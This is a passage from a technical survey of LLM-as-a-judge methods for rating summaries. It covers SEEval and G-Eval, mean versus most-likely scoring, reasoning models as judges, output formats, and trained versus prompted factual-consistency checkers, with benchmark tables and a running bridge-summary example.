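Writing an analysis of each summary makes every reply longer. SEEval, a method from Wu and colleagues, has the model do its extra writing once per quality dimension instead. The idea comes from educational psychology. In a 1983 experiment by Dianne Berry, people who explained their reasoning aloud while solving concrete problems later correctly solved 89.6% of a set of abstract problems, compared with 22.9% for people who had not.

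SEEval works in three stages:

1. The model receives the G-Eval prompt for one dimension, followed by questions about what the task means to it, what is new in it and how it relates to what the model already knows.
2. The model writes its answer, called a self-explanation, at temperature 0.
3. The program adds the questions and the self-explanation to the G-Eval prompt and uses this longer prompt to rate every text.

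The self-explanation, like the evaluation steps, is about the task and is the same for every summary. Wu and colleagues expect it to help because the model may restate the task in terms closer to its training data and may break a vague criterion into smaller, more objective checks.

They compared SEEval with plain G-Eval and with Chiang and Lee's analyse-then-rate prompt. These are the average Spearman correlations on SummEval:

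| Method | Claude 3 Sonnet, 20 samples | Claude 3 Sonnet, single score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single | Command R+, single | Mistral Large 2, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.530 | 0.496 | 0.537 | 0.462 | 0.547 |
| SEEval | 0.528 | 0.524 | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.564 |

SEEval beats plain G-Eval in every column, though only by a small margin of 0.016 to 0.044. It also has the highest average on Topical-Chat with each of the three newer models. Analysing each summary is much less dependable. It raised the single-score correlation by 0.027 for Mistral Large 2, left it unchanged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered it by 0.043 for Command R+.

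The results behind the averages varied by criterion. With single scores from Claude 3 Sonnet, SEEval was ahead of G-Eval by 0.072 on consistency and 0.052 on relevance but slightly behind on fluency, scoring 0.461 against G-Eval's 0.470.

Sampling is slow. G-Eval took 163,345 seconds (about 45 hours) to rate the 1,600 summaries on one dimension with 20 samples per summary, and 7,083 seconds (just under two hours) with a single score. Wu and colleagues describe SEEval as 20 times more efficient than the earlier methods, but all of that saving comes from taking one score instead of 20, which plain G-Eval can also do. With Claude 3 Sonnet, G-Eval did no worse on average with one score. A developer whose model returns token probabilities needs only one reply to get the whole distribution of scores.

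Wu and colleagues also argue that SEEval does best without sampling because random variation in each sub-task adds up to divergent scores, but the evidence for this is weak. On SummEval, SEEval's Kendall correlation was higher with single scores (0.474 against 0.444), but its Spearman correlation was slightly lower, and plain G-Eval's Kendall correlation rose by even more. Tied scores explain this pattern at least as well as compounding errors do.

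Neither G-Eval's steps nor SEEval's self-explanation draws on any human ratings, so a model that misunderstands the criterion will write its misunderstanding into the instructions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, propose a way to avoid this for tasks that already have some human-rated examples. A reasoning model rates each example several times, writing out its reasoning, and the program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the human score. For a text *x*<sub>i</sub> with human score *y*<sub>i</sub>, it keeps the set

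$$T'_i = \{\, t'_{i,j} : y'_{i,j} = y_i \,\}$$

where *t′*<sub>i,j</sub> is the model's *j*-th piece of reasoning and *y′*<sub>i,j</sub> the score it led to. The surviving reasoning then serves as training data for an open model or as raw material for better instructions. For the instructions, another prompt summarises ten pieces of reasoning per score level into a step-by-step procedure. The program also extracts short criticisms from 50 pieces per level, groups similar ones and uses the most typical to describe what each score means.

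Zhang, Gao and colleagues give the example of a rating guide for the complexity of short stories. In the original guide, a story scoring 3 has some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas, while in the rewritten one it introduces several elements without developing or integrating them. They report that both the training and the rewritten guides significantly improved agreement with human ratings, and that the guides also increased agreement between different companies' models. They acknowledge that reasoning can be wrong even when it ends in the right score, so the method doesn't recover what the human raters thought.

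### The average score and the likeliest score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the most thorough comparison of scoring rules in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They gave a model two responses to the same request, one of which people had preferred, and checked whether the model's scores ranked the preferred response higher. A correct order earned one point and a tie half a point. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained for judging.

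Taking the mean of the score distribution, as G-Eval does, beat taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o scored responses separately on a 9-point scale, its most likely scores were tied on 17% of the roughly 3,000 pairs in RewardBench. The mean favoured the better response in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores were tied on 35% of the pairs, and its mean favoured the better response in 69% of those ties. Small differences in probability therefore help identify the better response. A finer scale did not reduce the ties, as GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 20% of the pairs when it used 99 points instead of 9.

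Wang and colleagues also tried a more cautious score, which lowers the mean μ when the model puts some probability on much lower scores:

$$\text{score} = \mu - \sqrt{\sum_i p(s_i)\,\max(\mu - s_i,\, 0)^2}$$

A plain average gives a 3 both to a text that is certain to get a 3 and to one with even odds of a 1 or a 5. The cautious score distinguishes them by subtracting a penalty for spread from the average. The first text keeps its 3, while the second gets 3 − 1.41 = 1.59. This raised accuracy on RewardBench only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

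Their other main finding goes against Chiang and Lee's advice to always ask for an explanation. When the program used the mean score, asking for no reasoning beat asking for a brief explanation first in 30 of 40 cases. The small models lost the most from reasoning, as these accuracies on RewardBench show for responses scored one at a time:

| Model | Likeliest score, with reasoning | Likeliest score, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
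|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Writing the explanation before the score concentrates the probability on fewer scores. For GPT-4o, reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of the score distribution from the equivalent of 0.82 points on the 9-point scale to 0.31. The mean then lies close to the most likely score, so averaging changes the rating little.

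### One line of reasoning or twenty?

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments averaged over different things. Wang and colleagues had the model write one explanation and then read off the probabilities of the scores that followed it. Chiang and Lee drew 20 replies, each with its own analysis, and averaged the 20 scores. If *z* stands for a possible analysis, the 20 replies estimate the full average:

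$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_z p(z) \sum_i p(s_i \mid z)\, s_i$$

Using a single explanation replaces the outer sum with one term. For candidate B, the bridge summary that has March where the article has May, the model might catch the error in half of its analyses and miss it in the other half, giving a 2 when it catches the error and a 5 when it doesn't. With one analysis, the score is 2 or 5, and the probabilities at the end don't show that another analysis could have led to the other score. The average over many analyses is about 3.5, which at least puts B below a summary that gets a 5 every time.

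Wu and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Sonnet fit this account. Adding an analysis raised the average Spearman correlation by 0.046 when they averaged 20 replies, but by only 0.009 when they took a single score. A developer who collects only one reply per text therefore has much less to gain from reasoning than Chiang and Lee's results suggest.

The preference data provide only limited evidence about rating summaries. The RewardBench pairs cover chat, safety, coding and mathematics, with one overall winner per pair, so they don't test whether a model can tell fluency from relevance or check a summary against an article. For MT-Bench, their other dataset, Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all the human judges agreed, which removes many of the close calls. Their scoring also rewards breaking ties more than tau-b does, because any tie-breaker that is right more than half the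 time raises accuracy, and there are no human ties that it could wrongly break. The advantage of the mean should carry over to choosing the better of two summaries, but the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet on SummEval's consistency ratings points the other way.

### Reasoning models as judges

Some current models reason about every text they rate, and developers can't turn this off.

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* uses G-Eval's prompts on SummEval to compare each reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason. Each cell gives the Kendall correlation without reasoning, then with it.

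| Pair | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 0.462 / 0.381 | 0.331 / 0.565 | 0.356 / 0.157 | 0.446 / 0.303 | 0.399 / 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5 32B / R1 Qwen 32B | 0.372 / 0.293 | 0.449 / 0.540 | 0.348 / 0.281 | 0.404 / 0.304 | 0.393 / 0.355 |
| Llama 3.3 70B / R1 Llama 70B | 0.487 / 0.380 | 0.293 / 0.228 | 0.284 / 0.330 | 0.437 / 0.322 | 0.375 / 0.315 |
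| Llama 3.1 8B / R1 Llama 8B | 0.142 / 0.169 | 0.312 / 0.251 | 0.094 / 0.148 | 0.364 / 0.128 | 0.228 / 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini / o3-mini (high effort) | 0.321 / 0.482 | 0.430 / 0.242 | 0.263 / 0.311 | 0.370 / 0.311 | 0.346 / 0.337 |

In every pair, the reasoning model has the lower correlation both on average and for relevance. The correlation for consistency, where reasoning might be expected to help most because the judge has to compare facts, rose for DeepSeek-R1 and the 32B Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. It fell in the other three pairs, by almost half for o3-mini. On Eval4NLP, a set of summaries whose human scores are not online and so can't have leaked into the training data, the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama reasoning models again did worse than their counterparts, while o3-mini did slightly better.

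Longer reasoning made hardly any difference. o3-mini's averages on SummEval were 0.335, 0.333 and 0.337 at low, medium and high effort. The reasoning models generally wrote more about summaries they scored lower, but the length of their reasoning predicted accuracy only weakly. The strongest correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the size of the error was −0.156, for o3-mini at high effort.

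Comparing these pairs doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, so matching them by size is a guess. The models in the other pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so R1's low correlation for fluency could come from its training rather than the reasoning it writes.

*SLMJury* makes a similar comparison among smaller models. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.520 with SummEval's human ratings, the highest of the 16 models in the study. Its two reasoning versions, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, reached 0.479 and 0.489. On the conversations in MT-Bench, however, Phi-4-Reasoning had a higher correlation than Phi-4, at 0.570 compared with 0.215.

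Two much larger language models, not people, produced the MT-Bench scores in that experiment. The improvement on conversations therefore shows that reasoning made Phi-4 agree more with other models, which may share its scoring tendencies. On the dataset with human ratings, reasoning slightly reduced agreement.

The clearest evidence in favour of reasoning is *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which tested Qwen 3 models on RewardBench. Developers can turn reasoning on and off in these models, so the comparison is cleaner than one between separately trained models. The judges were more accurate with reasoning on, even when the non-reasoning judges had examples, rubrics, reference answers or several attempts. Across tests for bias, reasoning judges kept the same verdict about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for non-reasoning judges. On a multilingual version of RewardBench,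 reasoning judges scored 84.45 on average and non-reasoning judges 75.57.

Both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues use preference judgements, but their results on reasoning conflict. This may be partly because Qwen 3 was trained to use long reasoning notes, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a brief explanation. The form of the answer may matter too, since choosing the better response doesn't depend on small differences between scores, whereas a mean score does.

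### Does the output format get in the way?

Some researchers suspect that following a fixed format, such as JSON, interferes with a model's reasoning. Deng and colleagues tested this with their three small models, which analyse each SummEval summary before rating it. They asked the models to give the rating either in a sentence ("The rating is ...") or in JSON.

Asking for JSON raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.372 to 0.411 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.385 to 0.396 for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 0.498 to 0.472 for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three. On school mathematics problems, it reduced Llama's accuracy from 82.3% to 51.8%. Much of that loss came from replies that broke the format. Such replies were rare when the models rated summaries.

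Deng and colleagues then separated the two jobs. In their method, DECO-G, the main model's prompt contains only the task. A small statistical model, trained to imitate the main model's replies, estimates at each token how likely the finished reply is to contain the required phrase. The program multiplies the two probabilities:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\big[P_{\text{format}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})\big]^{\gamma}$$

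Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the next token, α is the format requirement, and γ controls how strongly that requirement is enforced. A token that fits the analysis and leaves room for the rating phrase keeps a high probability, while one that would end the reply without a rating loses almost all of its probability.

DECO-G's averages were 0.418 for Llama, 0.408 for Qwen2.5 and 0.507 for Qwen3. Each was the best in its group, but beat the strongest alternative by only 0.004 to 0.009. For Qwen2.5, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.407 to 0.327, but gains on the other dimensions made up for it. Format therefore matters for rating summaries, but its effect is small and depends on the model. Choosing the better of two ordinary formats gives most of the benefit without DECO-G.

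### When is reasoning worth asking for?

The backbone model matters most. ChatGPT did poorly with G-Eval's score-only form and improved a lot when it could write an analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well with the score-only form and gained nothing from writing an analysis, while Command R+ got worse when it wrote one.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They tested 15 ways of prompting 25 open models to judge pairs of responses that people had also compared. Weaker models tended to gain more from elaborate prompts. The best method on average had the model analyse each response separately before comparing them. It ranked only seventh when each method ran on the model that suited it best.

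One of their four datasets, InstruSum, consists of summaries written to specific instructions, which makes it the closest to SummEval. GPT-4o picked the better summary 81.3% of the time with a plain prompt that asked only for a choice. With the longer prompts from three popular benchmarks, which often include a detailed evaluation plan, it scored between 73.7% and 76.5%. The reasoning model o1-mini also scored 81.3% with the plain prompt. But it beat GPT-4o by 88.6% to 84.5% on a set of responses where the worse answer is designed to look better at first sight.

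Whether reasoning helps also depends partly on the task. *SLMJury* also had its models decide whether a solution was right, given the correct answer, either in at most 10 tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 models that could do both, eight judged mathematics better with the quick verdict, and eight judged general questions better with reasoning. Matching a final number takes little reasoning, but working out what a pronoun refers to can take several steps. On a test of pronouns, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

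Some errors in summaries take more reasoning to detect than others. A wrong month is easy to check once the model has found the right sentence, but a false implication may need several steps. Rating relevance may not require any step-by-step reasoning, because it depends on how important a fact is to a reader. That could be why all five reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* did worse on relevance, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

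How much step-by-step reasoning helps, if at all, depends on how the score is calculated. If the program uses the score probabilities from a single reply, asking for the score alone and taking the mean is safer for most of the ordinary models in these tests. If it averages several independent replies, including an analysis in each is more likely to help, though every extra reply takes more computation. When human judges give most texts the same rating, as they do for consistency on SummEval, a single whole-number score can do better than either method.

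## Does it find factual errors better than metrics built for that purpose?

Strong language models, when prompted, find factual errors about as accurately as the best specially trained checkers, but cost much more. In the main result for G-Eval itself, from 2023, G-Eval with GPT-4 beat the trained metrics of the time on summaries that reword the article heavily, but had no clear lead on summaries that mostly copy it.

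### How the specialised metrics check a claim

A learned consistency metric estimates whether the source supports the summary. The false summary from the bridge example illustrates the main kinds. In the article, the council votes to close Harbour Bridge for repairs, and the work "will begin in May and last about six weeks". Candidate B reads, "The council will close Harbour Bridge in March for six weeks of repairs."

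FactCC, published by Kryściński and colleagues in 2020, is a BERT-based classifier that reads an article and a claim together and predicts whether they agree. They had no large collection of real errors, so they trained it on sentences from news articles, some of which they corrupted by rule, for example by swapping a name, number or date, or by adding a "not". B's wrong month looks a lot like these artificial errors, so FactCC has a good chance of rejecting it. Its training helps less when a summary exaggerates or draws a false conclusion, because the rules don't produce such errors.

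QAGS, also from 2020, uses questions. One model writes questions about the summary, and another answers each of them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the average overlap between the two answers:

| Question | Answer from B | Answer from the article | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the council close? | Harbour Bridge | Harbour Bridge | 1.0 |
| How long will the repairs take? | six weeks | about six weeks | 0.8 |
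| When will the bridge close? | March | May | 0.0 |

B scores 0.6. If the first model had not generated the question about the date, B would have scored 0.9, so the method depends on that model generating the right questions.

SummaC, from 2022, relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It pairs every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary and estimates the probability of entailment *e*<sub>ij</sub> for each pair. The simplest version, SummaC-ZS, takes the best-supporting article sentence *i* for each of the *n* summary sentences *j*, then averages:

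$$\text{SummaC-ZS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i e_{ij}$$

No sentence in the article entails B, so B would probably get a low score. But so would the editor's correct summary, which has May in place of March. One article sentence mentions the council closing the bridge and another gives the month and the duration, but neither entails the whole summary.

AlignScore, from 2023, reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with a longer chunk of the article. The bridge article fits into one chunk, so the model can combine information from its sentences. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlignScore was also trained on a wider range of material, with 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

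MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a model trained on examples that require combining sentences. To make these examples, GPT-3.5 first split a true claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. If the fact is that the bridge will close in May, the sentences could be "The bridge will close on the day the repairs start" and "The repairs start in the second week of May". GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained both sentences and another that left one out. Only the first document supports the claim, so the model can't judge the claim by its plausibility alone.

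In a second procedure, the developers deleted sentences from real documents one at a time to see which facts were no longer supported. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. The best of the resulting models has 770 million parameters. It should classify candidate B's claim of a March closure as unsupported, because the source contains no evidence for it.

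Real errors can be subtler than a wrong month. *MiniCheck* includes a television interview whose summary says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert in the transcript accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Finding the error requires noticing that the sentence makes a claim about weather and then working out what the expert's reply implies.

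### Prompted models and trained checkers in 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of documents and claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Four of its 11 datasets consist entirely of summaries: two of news articles (AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum) and two of interviews and meetings (from a collection called TofuEval). The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

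$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims caught}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In AggreFact-CNN, 501 of 558 claims are supported, so a checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing at random.

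*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. Both judged the same 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets.

| | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims approved | 14.1% | 23.2% |
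| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

The difference in balanced accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the two models make different mistakes. Jev approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra approved 28, but Jev wrongly rejected fewer supported claims. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort improved its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, found the same trade-off with other models. They founded a company that sells a fact-checking system, which sends each claim to two decision models and, when needed, to a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, balanced accuracy was 79.6% for the frontier model alone, 78.7% and 77.8% for the decision models, and 80.0% for the full system. The frontier model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones, while the decision models accepted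 about 89% and caught about 67%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false. At those rates, the frontier model would catch about 80 of them and raise about 180 false alarms, while the better decision model would catch 68 and raise about 95. Most of the claims flagged by either model would therefore be true. A publisher of medical summaries might accept the frontier model's extra false alarms to catch more errors, but a team with little time for review might not.

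Balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly:

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model (2026), on a sample | Prompted | 79.6% |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters (2026) | Trained | 79.5% |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion (2026) | Trained | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion (2024) | Trained | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Prompted | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Prompted | 75.9% |
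| GPT-4 (2023) | Prompted | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million (2024)* | Trained | 74.7% |
| AlignScore (2023)* | Trained | 70.4% |
| SummaC-ZS (2022)* | Trained | 67.9% |

*On the original ten datasets.

Specialised metrics from before 2024 are clearly behind prompted models, but newer trained checkers have kept pace with them despite being much smaller. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Without this training, asking the same base model to reason step by step lowered its balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. A model that small apparently needs to be trained to reason about evidence before reasoning helps it.

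FaithLens, the eight-billion-parameter checker from Si and colleagues, also explains its verdicts. Its training examples came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers discarded an example if its verdict was wrong or its explanation didn't make the small model more confident in the right answer. Later in training, they rewarded explanations that enabled an untrained model to reach the right verdict.

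Si and colleagues tested it on LLM-AggreFact and a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning. They used a cleaned version because earlier researchers had judged 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the two results, so these figures aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

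| Checker | News (CNN) | News (XSum) | Interviews (TofuEval) | Meetings (TofuEval) | Average, 12 datasets | Cost, 1,200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 86.3 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
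| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 80.7 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | $7.30 |

FaithLens's lead of 0.3 over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but FaithLens costs about 150 times less. No checker is best on every kind of summary. GPT-5.2 is the best of the six on CNN, ties for last on XSum and is well behind DeepSeek-V3.2 on meeting summaries.

The price gap already existed in 2024, when checking 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. On TofuEval, MiniCheck had higher balanced accuracy on the interviews (73.6% against 71.4%), while GPT-4 did better on the meetings (79.9% against 77.3%).

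### Summaries chosen because checkers disagree about them

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, asked checkers to judge whole summaries. Some of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, one of the trained models in the comparison. These are the balanced accuracies with the best of the prompts for whole summaries:

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
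|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1, 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore, 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |

The AggreFact summaries come from older summarisers such as BART, while the other three sets contain text from large language models. AlignScore does reasonably well on the older summaries but is close to chance on two of the newer sets. The prompted models and the larger MiniCheck do well on every set except FaithBench.

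FaithBench contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles. Its developers chose articles whose summaries existing checkers often disagreed about. GPT-4o and HHEM were among those checkers, so the selection itself lowers their scores. *FaithBench* (2024) acknowledges that rankings on such hard cases don't reflect rankings on ordinary summaries. GPT-4o's score of 62.5% therefore doesn't mean that it misjudges more than a third of ordinary summaries.

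A prompted model can do much better on these cases if it sees how people judged similar ones. Tamber and colleagues showed o3-mini nine summaries of an article, with human notes marking the errors, before asking it about a tenth summary of the same article. This raised its balanced accuracy to 84.0%. The method requires human-annotated summaries of every article, so it suits a fixed benchmark that tests new summarisers on the same articles.

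### G-Eval on copied and reworded summaries

None of these studies tests G-Eval's own prompt for factual errors. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2023 on the QAGS benchmark, the human-rated summaries released with the QAGS metric. The benchmark contains 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, generated by a system that mostly copies phrases from the article, and 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from the XSum dataset, generated by a BART model that rewords heavily. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article, and a summary's score is the average of those judgements.

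The table shows Pearson correlations with the human scores. The averages are recalculated from the two parts because the published averages for the QAGS metric and GPT-4 are slightly too high.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail (mostly copied) | XSum (reworded) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.357 | 0.024 | 0.190 |
| BERTScore | 0.576 | 0.024 | 0.300 |
| FactCC | 0.416 | 0.297 | 0.356 |
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 | 0.360 |
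| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.459 |
| UniEval | 0.682 | 0.461 | 0.571 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.477 | 0.211 | 0.344 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.558 | 0.595 |

GPT-4 averages only 0.023 above UniEval. It trails both UniEval and BARTScore on the copied summaries but leads by almost 0.10 on the reworded ones.

BARTScore, which measures likelihood, works well when most of the summary is copied from the article, because a false word is less probable than the rest. In a reworded summary, many accurate words are improbable too, so low probability no longer distinguishes the false one. GPT-4 can compare meanings, which matters more as the summary's wording differs more from the article's.

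How the benchmark is scored may also contribute. G-Eval's prompt for this task is a yes/no question about factual inconsistency instead of a 1-to-5 rating. This suits XSum, where a summary is a single sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, a three-sentence summary can get a human score of 0.67 if one sentence is false and gets 0 if all three are, but the correct answer to the question is "yes" in both cases.

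Whether GPT-4 trails on the copied summaries also depends on the correlation coefficient. Its Spearman correlation on CNN/DailyMail is 0.685, compared with 0.680 for BARTScore and 0.662 for UniEval. The three metrics are probably about equally good on copied summaries, and GPT-4 is probably better on reworded ones.

GPT-3.5's average Pearson correlation is 0.344, lower than that of FactCC, which runs on a far smaller model. Liu and colleagues conclude that judging consistency depends heavily on the model's capability. The prompt probably lowers the correlation further, because it doesn't ask for any reasoning before the answer. But GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation, which measures how well it ranks the summaries, is 0.461, above BARTScore's 0.420. A few outlying scores could explain why its Pearson correlation is lower.

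Small open models can now match GPT-4's 2023 result on reworded summaries. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, reran the benchmark with a prompt that asks for ratings from 1 to 5 and a short explanation of each. These are Kendall correlations, with GPT-4's figures from the original paper:

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 |
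| SummaC, trained version | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| BARTScore | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 (2023) | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Qwen2-7B's lead over GPT-4 on XSum may partly result from ties between whole-number ratings. As in 2023, BARTScore is competitive on summaries that copy the source text and far behind on those that reword it. Nguyen and colleagues overstate the advantage of language models on CNN/DailyMail because they compare them with SummaC, which scores 0.48, rather than BARTScore, which scores 0.57 in their own results.

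### One wrong fact in a long summary

A single score can hide an error by averaging it with everything the summary gets right. Suppose candidate B is one sentence in a five-sentence summary, and SummaC gives it 0.05 and the four true sentences 0.95 each. The average is 0.77. A second summary has five true but loosely worded sentences that score 0.75 each, so it ranks below the summary with the wrong month. Using the lowest sentence score instead would reverse the order, with 0.05 for the first summary and 0.75 for the second.

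A rating from 1 to 5 has the same weakness. One model may give a 4 to a summary that is accurate except for a wrong month, while another gives it a 2, and G-Eval's prompt doesn't specify which score is right. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that language-model judges, including G-Eval, tend to rate faithfulness higher than people do. One possible cause is that they give too little weight to isolated errors.

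Asking a yes/no question avoids the averaging, but the model still has to find one false detail among many true ones. Hobbs and Hinson's results on AggreFact-CNN show how often this fails. Reading each summary as a whole, one of their decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while their full system, which checks the parts separately, caught 33. The decision model missed swapped sides, wrong times and quantities, and a writer whom the article never names. The full system got 15 verdicts right that the decision model got wrong, and in eight of them the difference came from reading one sentence at a time. (AI agents, not people, sorted these errors.)

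The full system also combines several models, so its better score isn't due only to checking the parts separately. The frontier model did nearly as well by reading whole summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 75.0% on a sample of this dataset, compared with 77.1% for the full system. A strong model seems to need less help finding the wrong detail.

### Checking claim by claim

A claim-level checker splits the summary into short statements, each containing one fact. Candidate B becomes "The council will close Harbour Bridge", "The closure will begin in March", "The closure will last six weeks" and "The closure is for repairs". The checker compares each statement with the article, and the summary passes only if every statement does. Here the second statement fails, so the reader learns that the month is wrong, which is much more useful than a score of 3.

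The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker accepts a true statement 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a summary with eight true statements passes only 66% of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>). On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for one of its decision models alone. In a sample from this dataset, many of the system's errors were rejections of fair paraphrases or of claims with a trivial detail missing.

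Several studies have measured whether splitting improves accuracy overall, and the gains are small or absent for strong models:

| Checker | Measure | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Macro-F1, 12 datasets | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| FaithLens | Macro-F1, 12 datasets | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | Balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million | Balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact | 74.7% | 73.3% |
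| MiniCheck, 7 billion | Balanced accuracy, four summary datasets | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| AlignScore, 355 million | Balanced accuracy, four summary datasets | 58.3% | 65.2% |

Splitting changes the results on LLM-AggreFact only slightly, partly because many of its claims are already single sentences. The last two rows, from Tamber and colleagues, start from whole summaries. There, splitting helped AlignScore a lot, especially on text from newer language models, but made the larger MiniCheck worse on average. On the difficult FaithBench summaries, however, it raised AlignScore from 50.3% to 62.8% and MiniCheck from 55.7% to 60.1%.

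Splitting sentences into smaller facts also roughly doubled the cost of checking the 13,000 claims with GPT-4, from $107 to $212, for a gain of 0.3 points. Even without splitting, checking a response sentence by sentence with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. A small trained checker is much cheaper at this level of detail.

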